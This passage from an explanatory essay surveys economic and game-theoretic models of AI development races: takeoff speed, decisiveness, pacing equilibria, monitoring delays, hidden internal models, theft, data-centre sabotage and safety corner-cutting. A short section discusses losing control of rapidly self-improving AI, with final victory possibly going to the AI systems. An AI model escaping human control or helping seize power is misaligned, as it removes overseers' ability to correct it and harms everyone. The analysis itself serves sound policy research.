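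Rewards could continue even if growth is fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes Hanson as expecting a transition in the world economy at some point in the next few centuries. Over roughly a decade, the economy would go from doubling about every 15 years, as it does now, to doubling every few months. He claims that many firms would share in this growth, because a single innovation is usually tiny compared with the world economy.

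Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, reached a similar view with a different argument. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably have a slightly worse AI before anybody has an extremely capable one. That slightly worse AI would already transform the economy, and would give its owner almost as much military power as the extremely capable one. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than today's growth.

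This argument matters for race models because it puts large rewards before the threshold. A firm with the slightly worse AI can sell it straight away, and a rival that later crosses the threshold enters a world that already has systems nearly as good as its own. The obvious objection is that similar technology can have very different effects. Chimpanzees' brains have a lot in common with human brains, but chimpanzees make only simple tools, while humans have reached the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly.

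Smooth progress does not by itself stop one developer from dominating. The case for continuing rewards also depends on how easily technology spreads and on whether the followers would act together. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* summarises the argument before disputing it. On this argument, growth would be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and would spread among many projects through trade and theft. Some other projects would always be only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner, and coalitions of them would offset its advantage.

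*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), by Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers, models a contest like this. Two firms compete in each industry, and a firm that has fallen behind must draw level before it can take the lead. Both firms earn profits all the time, in amounts that depend on the gap between them, and there is no last step. Firms that are level have a strong reason to innovate, because a step ahead would let them escape close competition. But innovation in the model is harmless, so the model can't show whether firms would stop when the next step became dangerous.

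### A race that ends only when the firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms would push a dangerous technology if there were no prize at the end. They open with an exchange from January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

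Each firm's capability rises at a constant speed until the firm stops. Stopping is assumed to be irreversible because rebuilding a firm's teams and infrastructure might be too expensive. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and the firm keeps earning after it stops. The hazard rate depends on the capability of the more advanced firm and drops to zero once both have stopped, as if there were a tripwire at some unknown level of capability.

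The race can therefore end, and the firms' positions are then fixed. But the firms choose when it ends, and no level of capability brings a prize.

Suppose both firms have reached the same capability, and one believes its rival will stay there permanently. Another month of development would raise all the firm's future profits by some percentage, but it might also cause a disaster that ended them. If profits would grow by 5% and the hazard is 3% a month, continuing is worth the risk, but it no longer is once the hazard reaches 5%. The frozen-rival ceiling is the capability at which the two rates are equal. The firm's patience doesn't affect this ceiling, because the firm earns its current profit in the meantime whether it stops or continues.

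While both firms are racing, the belief that the rival is frozen is false, and it is the most optimistic belief a firm could hold. Yet if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past the ceiling. When a firm is at the ceiling and its rival stops, the rival is now frozen, so the firm stops too. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. If it continues, the best it can hope for is that its rival stands still, and even then the extra risk would not be worth taking. The argument also works with more than two firms, since each one that stops can count on the others to follow.

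To put numbers on the ceiling, Fudenberg and Koh use a score contest, which is the difference form with capability as the score. A firm with capability x against a rival's y earns

A₀e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first part is a market that grows at rate β with the firm's own capability. The second is the firm's share of that market, and γ is the decisiveness. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially with capability at rate κ. When the firms are level, a little progress raises a firm's profit at rate β + γ/2. The β comes from the growth of the market, and the γ/2 from taking customers from the rival, who has half of them. The ceiling is the capability at which the hazard reaches that rate:

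(1/κ) log((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

There is also a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival stayed at the start. In every equilibrium, at least one firm reaches it. The table gives the floor and the ceiling for β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, with the probability that a race to the ceiling causes a disaster on the way.

| Decisiveness (γ) | Floor | Ceiling | Risk of disaster by the ceiling |
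|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

If the two firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop at a capability of about 1.0 whatever the value of γ. Each keeps half the market while they advance together, so they gain only the market's growth rate of 0.3, and the hazard reaches 0.3 at a capability of 1.0. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for γ = 1, both firms instead continue to 3.5. The risk of disaster rises from 22% to 78%, and neither firm gains any market share. So the profit from being slightly ahead can be enough to make a race very dangerous, even without a finish line or a winner's prize.

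At γ = 2 the race probably stops short of the ceiling. Once γ is above about 1.8, one firm in the calculated equilibrium gives up early, and the other continues only until it has so much of the market that little is left to take. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the hazard grows. If the hazard stayed at 0.2 forever, profits would always grow faster than the hazard and there would be no ceiling.

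### When a rival's stop is hard to see

The ceiling holds only if each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm finds out only after a random delay. Until the rival learns that a firm has stopped, it keeps advancing, which reduces the stopped firm's profits and prolongs the hazard. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, so racing for ever is an equilibrium even though it makes disaster certain.

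In the numerical example, the hazard is already so high at the start that both firms would like to stop together. If a firm's current profit is 1 per unit of time, stopping together is worth 10 to it and racing for ever about 1.2. Racing for ever is still an equilibrium if the news takes, on average, more than 15 units of time to arrive.

That is a very long delay, because disaster comes after one unit of time on average. With a delay of 15, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of hearing the news before a disaster, yet that is enough to make stopping as good as racing. Slow monitoring is therefore a serious problem in this example only if the delay is extremely long. Firms need faster news if their own progress is more profitable or if they are less patient. They can manage with slower news if the hazard is higher or if a rival's progress does them more damage, since both make an endless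 race less attractive.

Even with faster news, each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so the race becomes a war of attrition in which each holds out, hoping the other will give in. With fast enough monitoring, they go only slightly past the ceiling, and the expected overshoot shrinks in proportion to the average monitoring delay.

The danger is greater if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever it learned. Suppose news takes two units of time on average to arrive in the same example. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing for ever are both equilibria. Above 17%, a rational firm would rather stop first than race for ever. If each firm gives its rival a 50% chance of being rational,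 the probability that two rational firms race for ever is at most about 4%.

Under such suspicion, faster news can make things worse. If each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being rational, both can agree to stop at once as long as the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, the agreement fails and both race forever, because each firm does better by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Below about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will respond quickly. An inspection scheme that only moderately speeds up the news could therefore break an agreement that worked without it.

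### Pacing as an equilibrium

A firm can slow down without leaving the race for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. The safety threshold rises at speed g, which is less than 1. Firms that pace match that speed without risk, while firms that race move at speed 1 and get ahead of the threshold.

In this model's profit formula, e^(αA − βB), α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers it. In the score contest, β was the growth rate of the market.

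The conditions for pacing are easiest to see if the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold. A firm that slows from speed 1 to speed g reduces the growth of its profit by (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets (1 − g)β back, because the rival takes less from it. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together if the hazard is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

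A leader whose rival will race regardless gets nothing back. It is willing to slow down and let the rival close the gap only if the hazard is above

(1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table compares three hazards, using a discount rate of 3 and measuring each value against a firm's current profit.

| Hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Equilibria |
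|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

The last column covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold. "Pacing only" means racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about harm to others, they would be willing to pace at lower hazards.

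Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader that is level with the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, at an effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader races immediately, it gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit. If it slows down and the rival catches up and races past the threshold, it gets 0.340. If the rival instead slows down too, their formulas give the leader about 0.370. A leader that would slow down if its rival did the same could therefore still race because it doubts that the rival would.

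Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race. Both firms pace until one of them races, and then both race for ever. The threat is credible if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, because racing is then a firm's best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in this case, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to racing for ever.

A threat like this works only if there is still time to carry it out. In a race for a single decisive prize, a firm that breaks the arrangement and wins has nothing more to fear from its rival. Without a finish line, the firm gains only a lead, and the race it starts puts its own later profits at risk. Restraint is therefore possible when there is no finish line, but only if the hazard is high enough and each firm finds out soon enough what the other is doing.

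The firms also have to start close to the safety threshold. Stopping ends the danger in *Racing to Ruin*, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the systems the firms have already built remain dangerous until safety work catches up. With a hazard of 0.75 and the other numbers unchanged, two level firms in the pacing equilibrium will pause only if they are less than about 0.04 above the threshold. Beyond that, they would lose more by waiting than by racing on. A race that starts at the threshold passes this point after accumulating a risk of only about 6%, so the opportunity to pause is brief.

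Faster safety work makes pacing easier because it reduces the growth that firms give up. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard of 0.3 was too low for pacing before, but is now high enough to rule out permanent racing. Under a constant hazard, both cutoffs approach zero as safety work approaches the firms' maximum speed. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close g gets to 1, because racing firms then move away from safety very slowly.

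### Why stronger rivalry can help or hurt

A larger β also makes pacing easier, even though it means that rivals do each other more damage. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 reduces the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the upper one at 1. In the score contest, by contrast, a larger γ made both firms go further into danger.

Increasing either β or γ makes a rival's progress more damaging to a firm, but only γ changes the firm's reward for its own progress. A larger β makes it less profitable for both firms to advance together, so they lose less by slowing down together. A larger γ increases the reward for a firm's own progress by as much as it increases the damage from its rival's, so joint progress is worth the same as before, but each firm has a stronger incentive to advance alone.

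When the firms are level, the score contest gives the same incentives as exponential profits with α equal to the market's growth rate plus γ/2, and β equal to γ/2. The lower cutoff depends on α − β, which is just the market's growth rate, so γ does not affect it. For a market growing at 0.3 and g = 1/2, raising γ from 1 to 2 leaves the lower cutoff at 0.15 and moves the upper one from 0.4 to 0.65. By this rough calculation, a more decisive contest does not rule out pacing, but it allows racing to remain an equilibrium at higher hazards. This equivalence becomes less accurate as the firms move apart, because a firm far ahead in a score contest has few customers left to win.

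The form of the rivalry between AI companies therefore matters as well as its intensity. If a rival's better model mainly forces everybody to cut prices, the situation is closer to a large β, and the companies have a common interest in slowing down. It is closer to a large γ if a slightly better model wins most of the customers.

### Hidden internal models

AI companies often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns no profit, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts to race, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

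Pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff and possible above the upper one, whatever the lag. Between the cutoffs, it is possible only if the lag is short enough. For α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula gives a longest lag of about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. One unit of lag is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. A lag of 0.27 would let a cheating firm build a secret lead of about 0.13. Racing together remains an equilibrium at any lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

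In Armstrong and colleagues' single-prize model, where each team chooses its safety level only once, knowing more about rivals could make teams less careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can use the same information to respond when a rival speeds up, and expecting that response discourages the rival from speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. Firms could do this by giving an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, continuing access to their internal research.

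## Whether takeoff speed decides the shape of the reward

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) states the usual pairing of a fast takeoff with a decisive prize more exactly than most accounts. It gives two conditions for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. The technology would have to increase military capability extremely rapidly, since rivals could keep up with a gradual increase, and it would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. Only the first condition is about speed. A fast takeoff could leave nuclear deterrence intact, and a slow one might conceivably erode it. Either speed can therefore occur with either kind of reward, and there is an argument for each of the four combinations.

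### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one developer is always six months ahead of its only rival, and the ratio form with m = 1 gives its chance of winning. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival and wins with probability 1.4/2.4, or 59%. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, which makes it 64 times as capable, and it wins with probability 64/65, or 98%. The formula and the six-month lead are the same in both cases, but the faster takeoff makes the leader almost certain to win.

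With a lead of L months and a doubling time of T months, the leader's odds are 2^(mL/T) to 1. Making progress 12 times faster has the same effect as multiplying m by 12. This is the best reason to expect the usual pairing, because a fast takeoff can make a mildly decisive contest behave like a very decisive one. But this holds only if capability affects the outcome. At m = 0.1, even a 64-fold advantage gives the leader only a 60% chance.

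The example also assumes that the lead stays at six months however fast capability grows. If the leader instead stays 1.4 times ahead in capability, its lead shrinks to half a month when capability doubles monthly, but its chance of winning stays at 59% whatever the speed.

The last assumption is that the outcome depends on the ratio of the two capabilities. If it depends on the difference, a slow takeoff can also become decisive if it continues long enough. For example, if both capabilities double every year and k = 1, a leader with capability 1.4 and a rival with capability 1 start with the leader having a 60% chance of winning. After about three years and four months, their capabilities are 14 and 10, and the leader's chance is 98%.

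| Assumptions | Capability doubles yearly | Capability doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, ratio form, m = 1 | 59% | 98% |
| Six-month lead, ratio form, m = 0.1 | 51% | 60% |
| Leader always 1.4 times ahead, ratio form, m = 1 | 59% | 59% |
| Six-month lead, difference form, rival's capability at 1 | 60% | over 99.99% |
| Six-month lead, difference form, rival's capability at 10 | 98% | over 99.99% |

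These figures describe only decisiveness. Takeoff speed may separately affect the prize gap, in which Roussel and colleagues include how quickly winning turns into military advantage, hostility between the states, and any benefits that spill over to the loser.

### A gradual takeoff with one winner

In a 2019 AI Impacts post, Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the idea that a soft takeoff, in which progress is gradual, rules out a single winner. He described a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A 30-year lead in technology was probably too small to let one power dominate the rest for much of history, but was probably enough during and after the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo inferred that the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, so it would be between 0.3 and 3 years in a soft takeoff. Leads of that size are already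 fairly common, and he thought one might last for the few years required.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew the last step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If developers rely only on their own discoveries, they are like two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. At full speed the cars are still three seconds apart, although the distance between them has grown. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The leader gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time collapses.

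The two cases correspond roughly to the first and third rows of the table. If the leader produces all its own progress, a six-month lead stays six months, and a faster takeoff helps the leader enormously. If nearly all progress is shared, a faster takeoff shrinks the lead in time about as fast as the lead needed for dominance, and the two effects cancel. The effect of takeoff speed therefore depends on how much of the progress happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo guesses that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough for one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

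The historical evidence for this is thin. A reader asked whether dominance might depend on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. He said it would be a striking confirmation to show that the years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in the rate of new ideas. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight the United States, since it might take over the government through technology-assisted lobbying and activism.

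### Outgrowing the world

A country might also win without fighting anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, starts from the fact that economies now grow roughly exponentially, so that two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. In Davidson's simplest model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, after t years,

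Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

If k = 0.02, a country that starts with an output of 2 initially grows at 4% a year, and one that starts with an output of 1 grows at 2%. The larger economy is six times the size of the smaller one after 20 years and 26 times after 24. (The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 25, so it must fail before then.) The lead in time is again constant, with the smaller country always exactly 25 years behind, and here it produces a winner even though growth starts out no faster than ordinary economic growth. Growth does have to become very fast eventually, with output doubling every couple of years, before one country can account for nearly all the output.

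If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a leader whose economy was about to double every year might accept a short slump.

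Davidson is more convinced by the objection that other countries copy technology. American AI would be worth most when combined with factories and workers elsewhere, and AI firms competing for German customers would end up helping to build advanced robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of allies is more likely to do this to authoritarian rivals, extending today's export controls on chips.

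*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reserves the word "race" for a contest with a clearly defined goal, and remarks that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Davidson describes something very close to one, in which the leader's share of world output might go from 60% to 90% to 99% without its winning on any particular day. The reward would be decisive, but it would still arrive continuously. A finish line might come later, if the leader used a temporary advantage to claim most of the solar system's energy. Less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth, so whoever held the rest could stay ahead even after others had caught up in technology. That would lock in the lead, which is the condition under which Rasmusen's continuing benefits become a final prize.

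Katzke and Futerman think a leader is unlikely to pull away gradually. The losing states would see that they were falling behind and could steal the technology or intervene militarily long before the leader's advantage became decisive. Gradual gains would also tend to spread across borders. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that a state can stay competitive without being at the technological frontier. These points make the strongest case for pairing a gradual takeoff with shared rewards. Davidson's argument answers only part of that case because he deliberately leaves out military intervention.

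*Against racing to AGI* adds that there may be no particular level of AI that confers dominance. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. If so, dominance depends on the size of the lead rather than on who crosses a threshold first, and a gradual takeoff stays competitive as long as the followers stay close.

### How a fast takeoff could keep rivals out

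The two sides also disagree about copying when takeoff is fast. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's post, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that technology spreads at a human pace. If AI makes research in one country 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere will still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it. By then it will be obsolete, because the leading country will make the equivalent of 50 years of ordinary progress every six months. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country with such a lead could outgrow everybody else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

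Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying a design at least as much as inventing one. But he conceded that six months could be a very large gap. Under the assumptions of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, he estimated that this gap was equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. A country using the older AI might well be too slow to catch up.

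They still disagree about what happens next. Davidson expects the burst of software progress to run out eventually, and expects the followers to then get AI about as good as the leader's. If it takes many more years to build the robots and factories, the followers may still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap, so that the leader would already own more than half of the useful physical capital.

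In Davidson's calculation for a single company, the outcome depends heavily on how fast its capital grows. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled this every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would have about $1.7 trillion. AI could go from human-level research to far beyond it equally fast in both cases, so a fast takeoff in AI research does little to decide the shape of the reward unless industry speeds up as well. Davidson later raised his estimate of the chance that capital would grow fast enough, because the company would by then have AI well above human level.

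Existing companies could also claim part of the reward. Davidson gives the example of ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. It could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI developer and wait six months to deal with the second-place developer. Kokotajlo doubts that it would hold out, because the leader's AI could buy the firm, hire away its staff or hack its systems.

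### Theft and sabotage

A rival that can steal the leader's models doesn't have to match the leader's research. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined attacks by the most capable states. Moving up to level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. In the six-month example with monthly doubling, if a thief always had the leader's model from half a month ago, the leader would be only 1.4 times as capable as the thief. The leader's chance of winning would fall from 98% back to 59%, provided the thief had enough chips and skill to use what it stole. Kokotajlo expects theft to become harder during an intelligence explosion, since AI systems would do the sensitive work, leaving no human employees to bribe.

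Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals will keep pace if their spies can get in, and may attack if they can't. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this threat of attack. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI could have insiders tamper with the training data. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this makes sabotage the default response, so no state could expect to finish such a project undisturbed.

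Sabotage also limits the prize, but unlike theft it does so by making it less likely that anybody wins. A contest formula can represent this with the extra constant that Jia and colleagues describe. Suppose the leader's capability is 64, the rival's is 1 and the constant is 65. The leader wins 49% of the time, the rival wins 1%, and nobody wins the other half. The constant leaves the leader's odds against the rival at 64 to 1 but halves the prize the leader can expect.

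The threat may not be credible, though. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A takeoff of several years would give other states time to notice and respond, while one of a few weeks might be over before they agreed on what they were seeing. Takeoff speed therefore matters here, in a way that supports the usual pairing of a fast takeoff with a winner-take-all reward. *Against racing to AGI* adds that attacks on data centres would not stop improvements in algorithms and chips, which would eventually let a state build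 the same system with less equipment, so sabotage might only postpone the prize.

### Nuclear weapons and the value of losing

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent that retaliation, which might require finding every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or building a missile defence that stopped every missile.

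Experts disagree about whether superintelligence could do this. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could defeat the most feared attacks even if superintelligence were behind them. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge this, and suggest that we may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

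If deterrents survived, the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes would shrink, but the contest would be just as decisive. Suppose the leader in a fast takeoff has a 98% chance of winning, and nuclear weapons protect the loser well enough that η is 0.3. If there is no disaster, the leader's expected payoff is 0.99 and the follower's is 0.71. With η = 1, the follower's would be only 0.02. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and that if AI threatens deterrence, it endangers international security whoever wins.

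### When nobody controls the winner

A decisive advantage also requires someone to control the AI that provides it. Katzke and Futerman argue that control is hardest under the very conditions that would produce such an advantage. To dominate other states that have advanced AI of their own, the leader would need a system that improves extremely quickly. Control methods that worked on one version might fail on a version many times more capable, and there would be little time to develop new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that let AI research run itself at full speed would probably lose control, and that the final victory might then go to the AI systems.

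This could reverse the advantage of speed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 90% chance of keeping control of its AI in a gradual takeoff and a 50% chance in a fast one. In the original six-month example, the leader's chance of both winning and staying in control is 0.59 × 0.9, or 53%, when capability doubles yearly, and 0.98 × 0.5, or 49%, when it doubles monthly. The leader is far more likely to beat the follower in the faster contest, but less likely to get any reward. The follower does not benefit either.

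A state might still go ahead. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, it will build. On these figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too, which is why Katzke and Futerman want the two countries to be able to verify each other's restraint.

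## Whether less decisive contests reduce corner-cutting

If a faster takeoff makes an AI race more decisive, it may also make developers more careless. A 2018 LessWrong forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, by the user rk with Nuño Sempere, gives the simplest argument for this. In its model, two developers have equal resources and divide them between capability and safety. The developer that puts more into capability is certain to win, and the more it has put into safety, the more likely its AI is to be safe.

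Suppose the developers are tied and each would build an AI that is 80% likely to be safe. If one of them moves a ten-thousandth of its budget from safety to capability, its chance of winning jumps from 50% to 100%, and its AI is still almost exactly 80% safe. The other developer then has the same reason to move slightly more, and so on until neither spends anything on safety. rk and Sempere describe the jump in payoff as a cliff. It exists even if a developer would much prefer its rival's success to a disaster, because as long as winning is at all better than losing, the developer can get a definite gain by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of safety.

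### When giving up safety pays

A tiny lead will rarely guarantee victory, so rk and Sempere also consider a chance of winning that changes smoothly. Let p be a developer's chance of winning, s the probability that its AI would be safe, and t the probability that its rival's would be. A safe win is worth a, a safe win by the rival is worth b, and a disaster is worth nothing. The developer's expected payoff is

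p × a × s + (1 − p) × b × t.

Moving a little money from safety to capability raises p by dp and lowers s by ds. The extra chance of winning replaces an outcome worth bt with one worth as, so the gain is dp × (as − bt). The developer's own safety matters only if it wins, so the loss is p × a × ds. The gain is larger than the loss if

(ds/s) / (dp/p) < 1 − bt/(as).

The left side is the relative fall in safety divided by the relative rise in the chance of winning. The right side is the share of its expected value that the developer loses if the rival wins instead. If both AIs would be equally safe, the right side equals the prize gap, 1 − b/a.

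Suppose extra spending on capability raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51% and lowers safety from 80% to 79%. The relative changes are 2% and 1.25%, so the left side is 1.25/2 = 0.625. The spending is worthwhile at a prize gap of 0.9 but not at 0.5. If the contest were twice as decisive, the same spending would raise the chance of winning to 52%, the left side would fall to about 0.31, and the spending would be worthwhile at both prize gaps. At a cliff, the left side is practically zero, so any prize gap makes the spending worthwhile.

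The right side can also be negative. If b is 0.9 times a, and the rival's AI would be 90% safe and the developer's own only 60% safe, the right side is −0.35. The developer should then spend more on safety even though this helps the rival win.

A reckless rival has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer cares only about whether the first AI is safe, so that b = a. It has a 10% chance of winning, and its AI would have a 90% chance of being safe, compared with 30% for its rival's. The first AI therefore has a 36% chance of being safe. Assume that as the developer moves its spending toward its rival's, its chance of winning rises linearly to 50% and its AI's chance of being safe falls linearly to 30%. Three-eighths of the way along, those chances are 25% and 67.5%, and the first AI has a 39% chance of being safe, so cutting some corners has made a disaster less likely.

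The post originally gave the wrong threshold for this case, and a commenter corrected it. If the rival's AI is r times as safe as the developer's, the relative fall in safety over the whole path is 1 − r. The right side of the condition is also 1 − r, so the two cancel, leaving p/(1/2 − p) < 1, or p < 1/4. The developer should therefore cut corners only while its chance of winning is below a quarter, however safe the two AIs are. But this assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If the rival also cut its safety spending, it could easily wipe out a gain of three percentage points.

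Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, commented that cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because developers are unsure who will win and one that isn't first to market can probably still capture a lot of value. Another commenter thought that most of the incentive to build unsafe AI comes from smooth rewards, and described a race of hundreds of rounds, each giving developers money and power in proportion to their investment in capability. rk accepted that this was an important case and added that fast takeoffs might then be safer, if developers knew they were coming. Without a cliff, how much safety developers give up depends on how steeply their rewards rise with capability.

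### More careful players, more reckless winners

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that steepness is the decisiveness, m. For two evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities, lowering safety by ds raises the chance of winning by m/4 × ds. The relative rise from 50% is m/2 × ds, so the left side of rk and Sempere's condition is 2/(ms). Cutting corners pays as long as this is less than the prize gap, η. The states therefore stop at

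s = 2/(mη),

or take complete precautions if the formula gives more than 1. At η = 0.9, both take complete precautions if m is 2, but s falls to 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10.

When one state is ahead, a less decisive contest also does harm, because the state that is behind wins more often and usually takes less care. The following table shows the model's solutions for a capability gap of 0.2 and a prize gap of 1.

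| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 45% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 45% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 35% | 76% |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 24% | 83% |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0 | 0% | 80% |

If m fell from 20 to 10 and the states kept the same safety levels, the laggard would win 36% of the time instead of 24%, and the risk would rise from 83% to 84%. But both states respond by taking more care, which lowers the risk to 76%. At moderate levels of decisiveness, this added care affects the risk much more than the laggard's extra wins do. At very high levels, the extra wins can matter more, which is why the risk in the table is slightly higher at m = 20 than in a contest the leader is sure to win.

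Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capabilities or nobody's, greater decisiveness always raises the risk, unless the risk is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of that case, the risk rises sharply with m, then falls slightly once m exceeds about 20.

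Unlike the states in the model, which know how decisive the race is, real governments have to guess. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could lead governments to take needless risks.

### What rivals should know about each other

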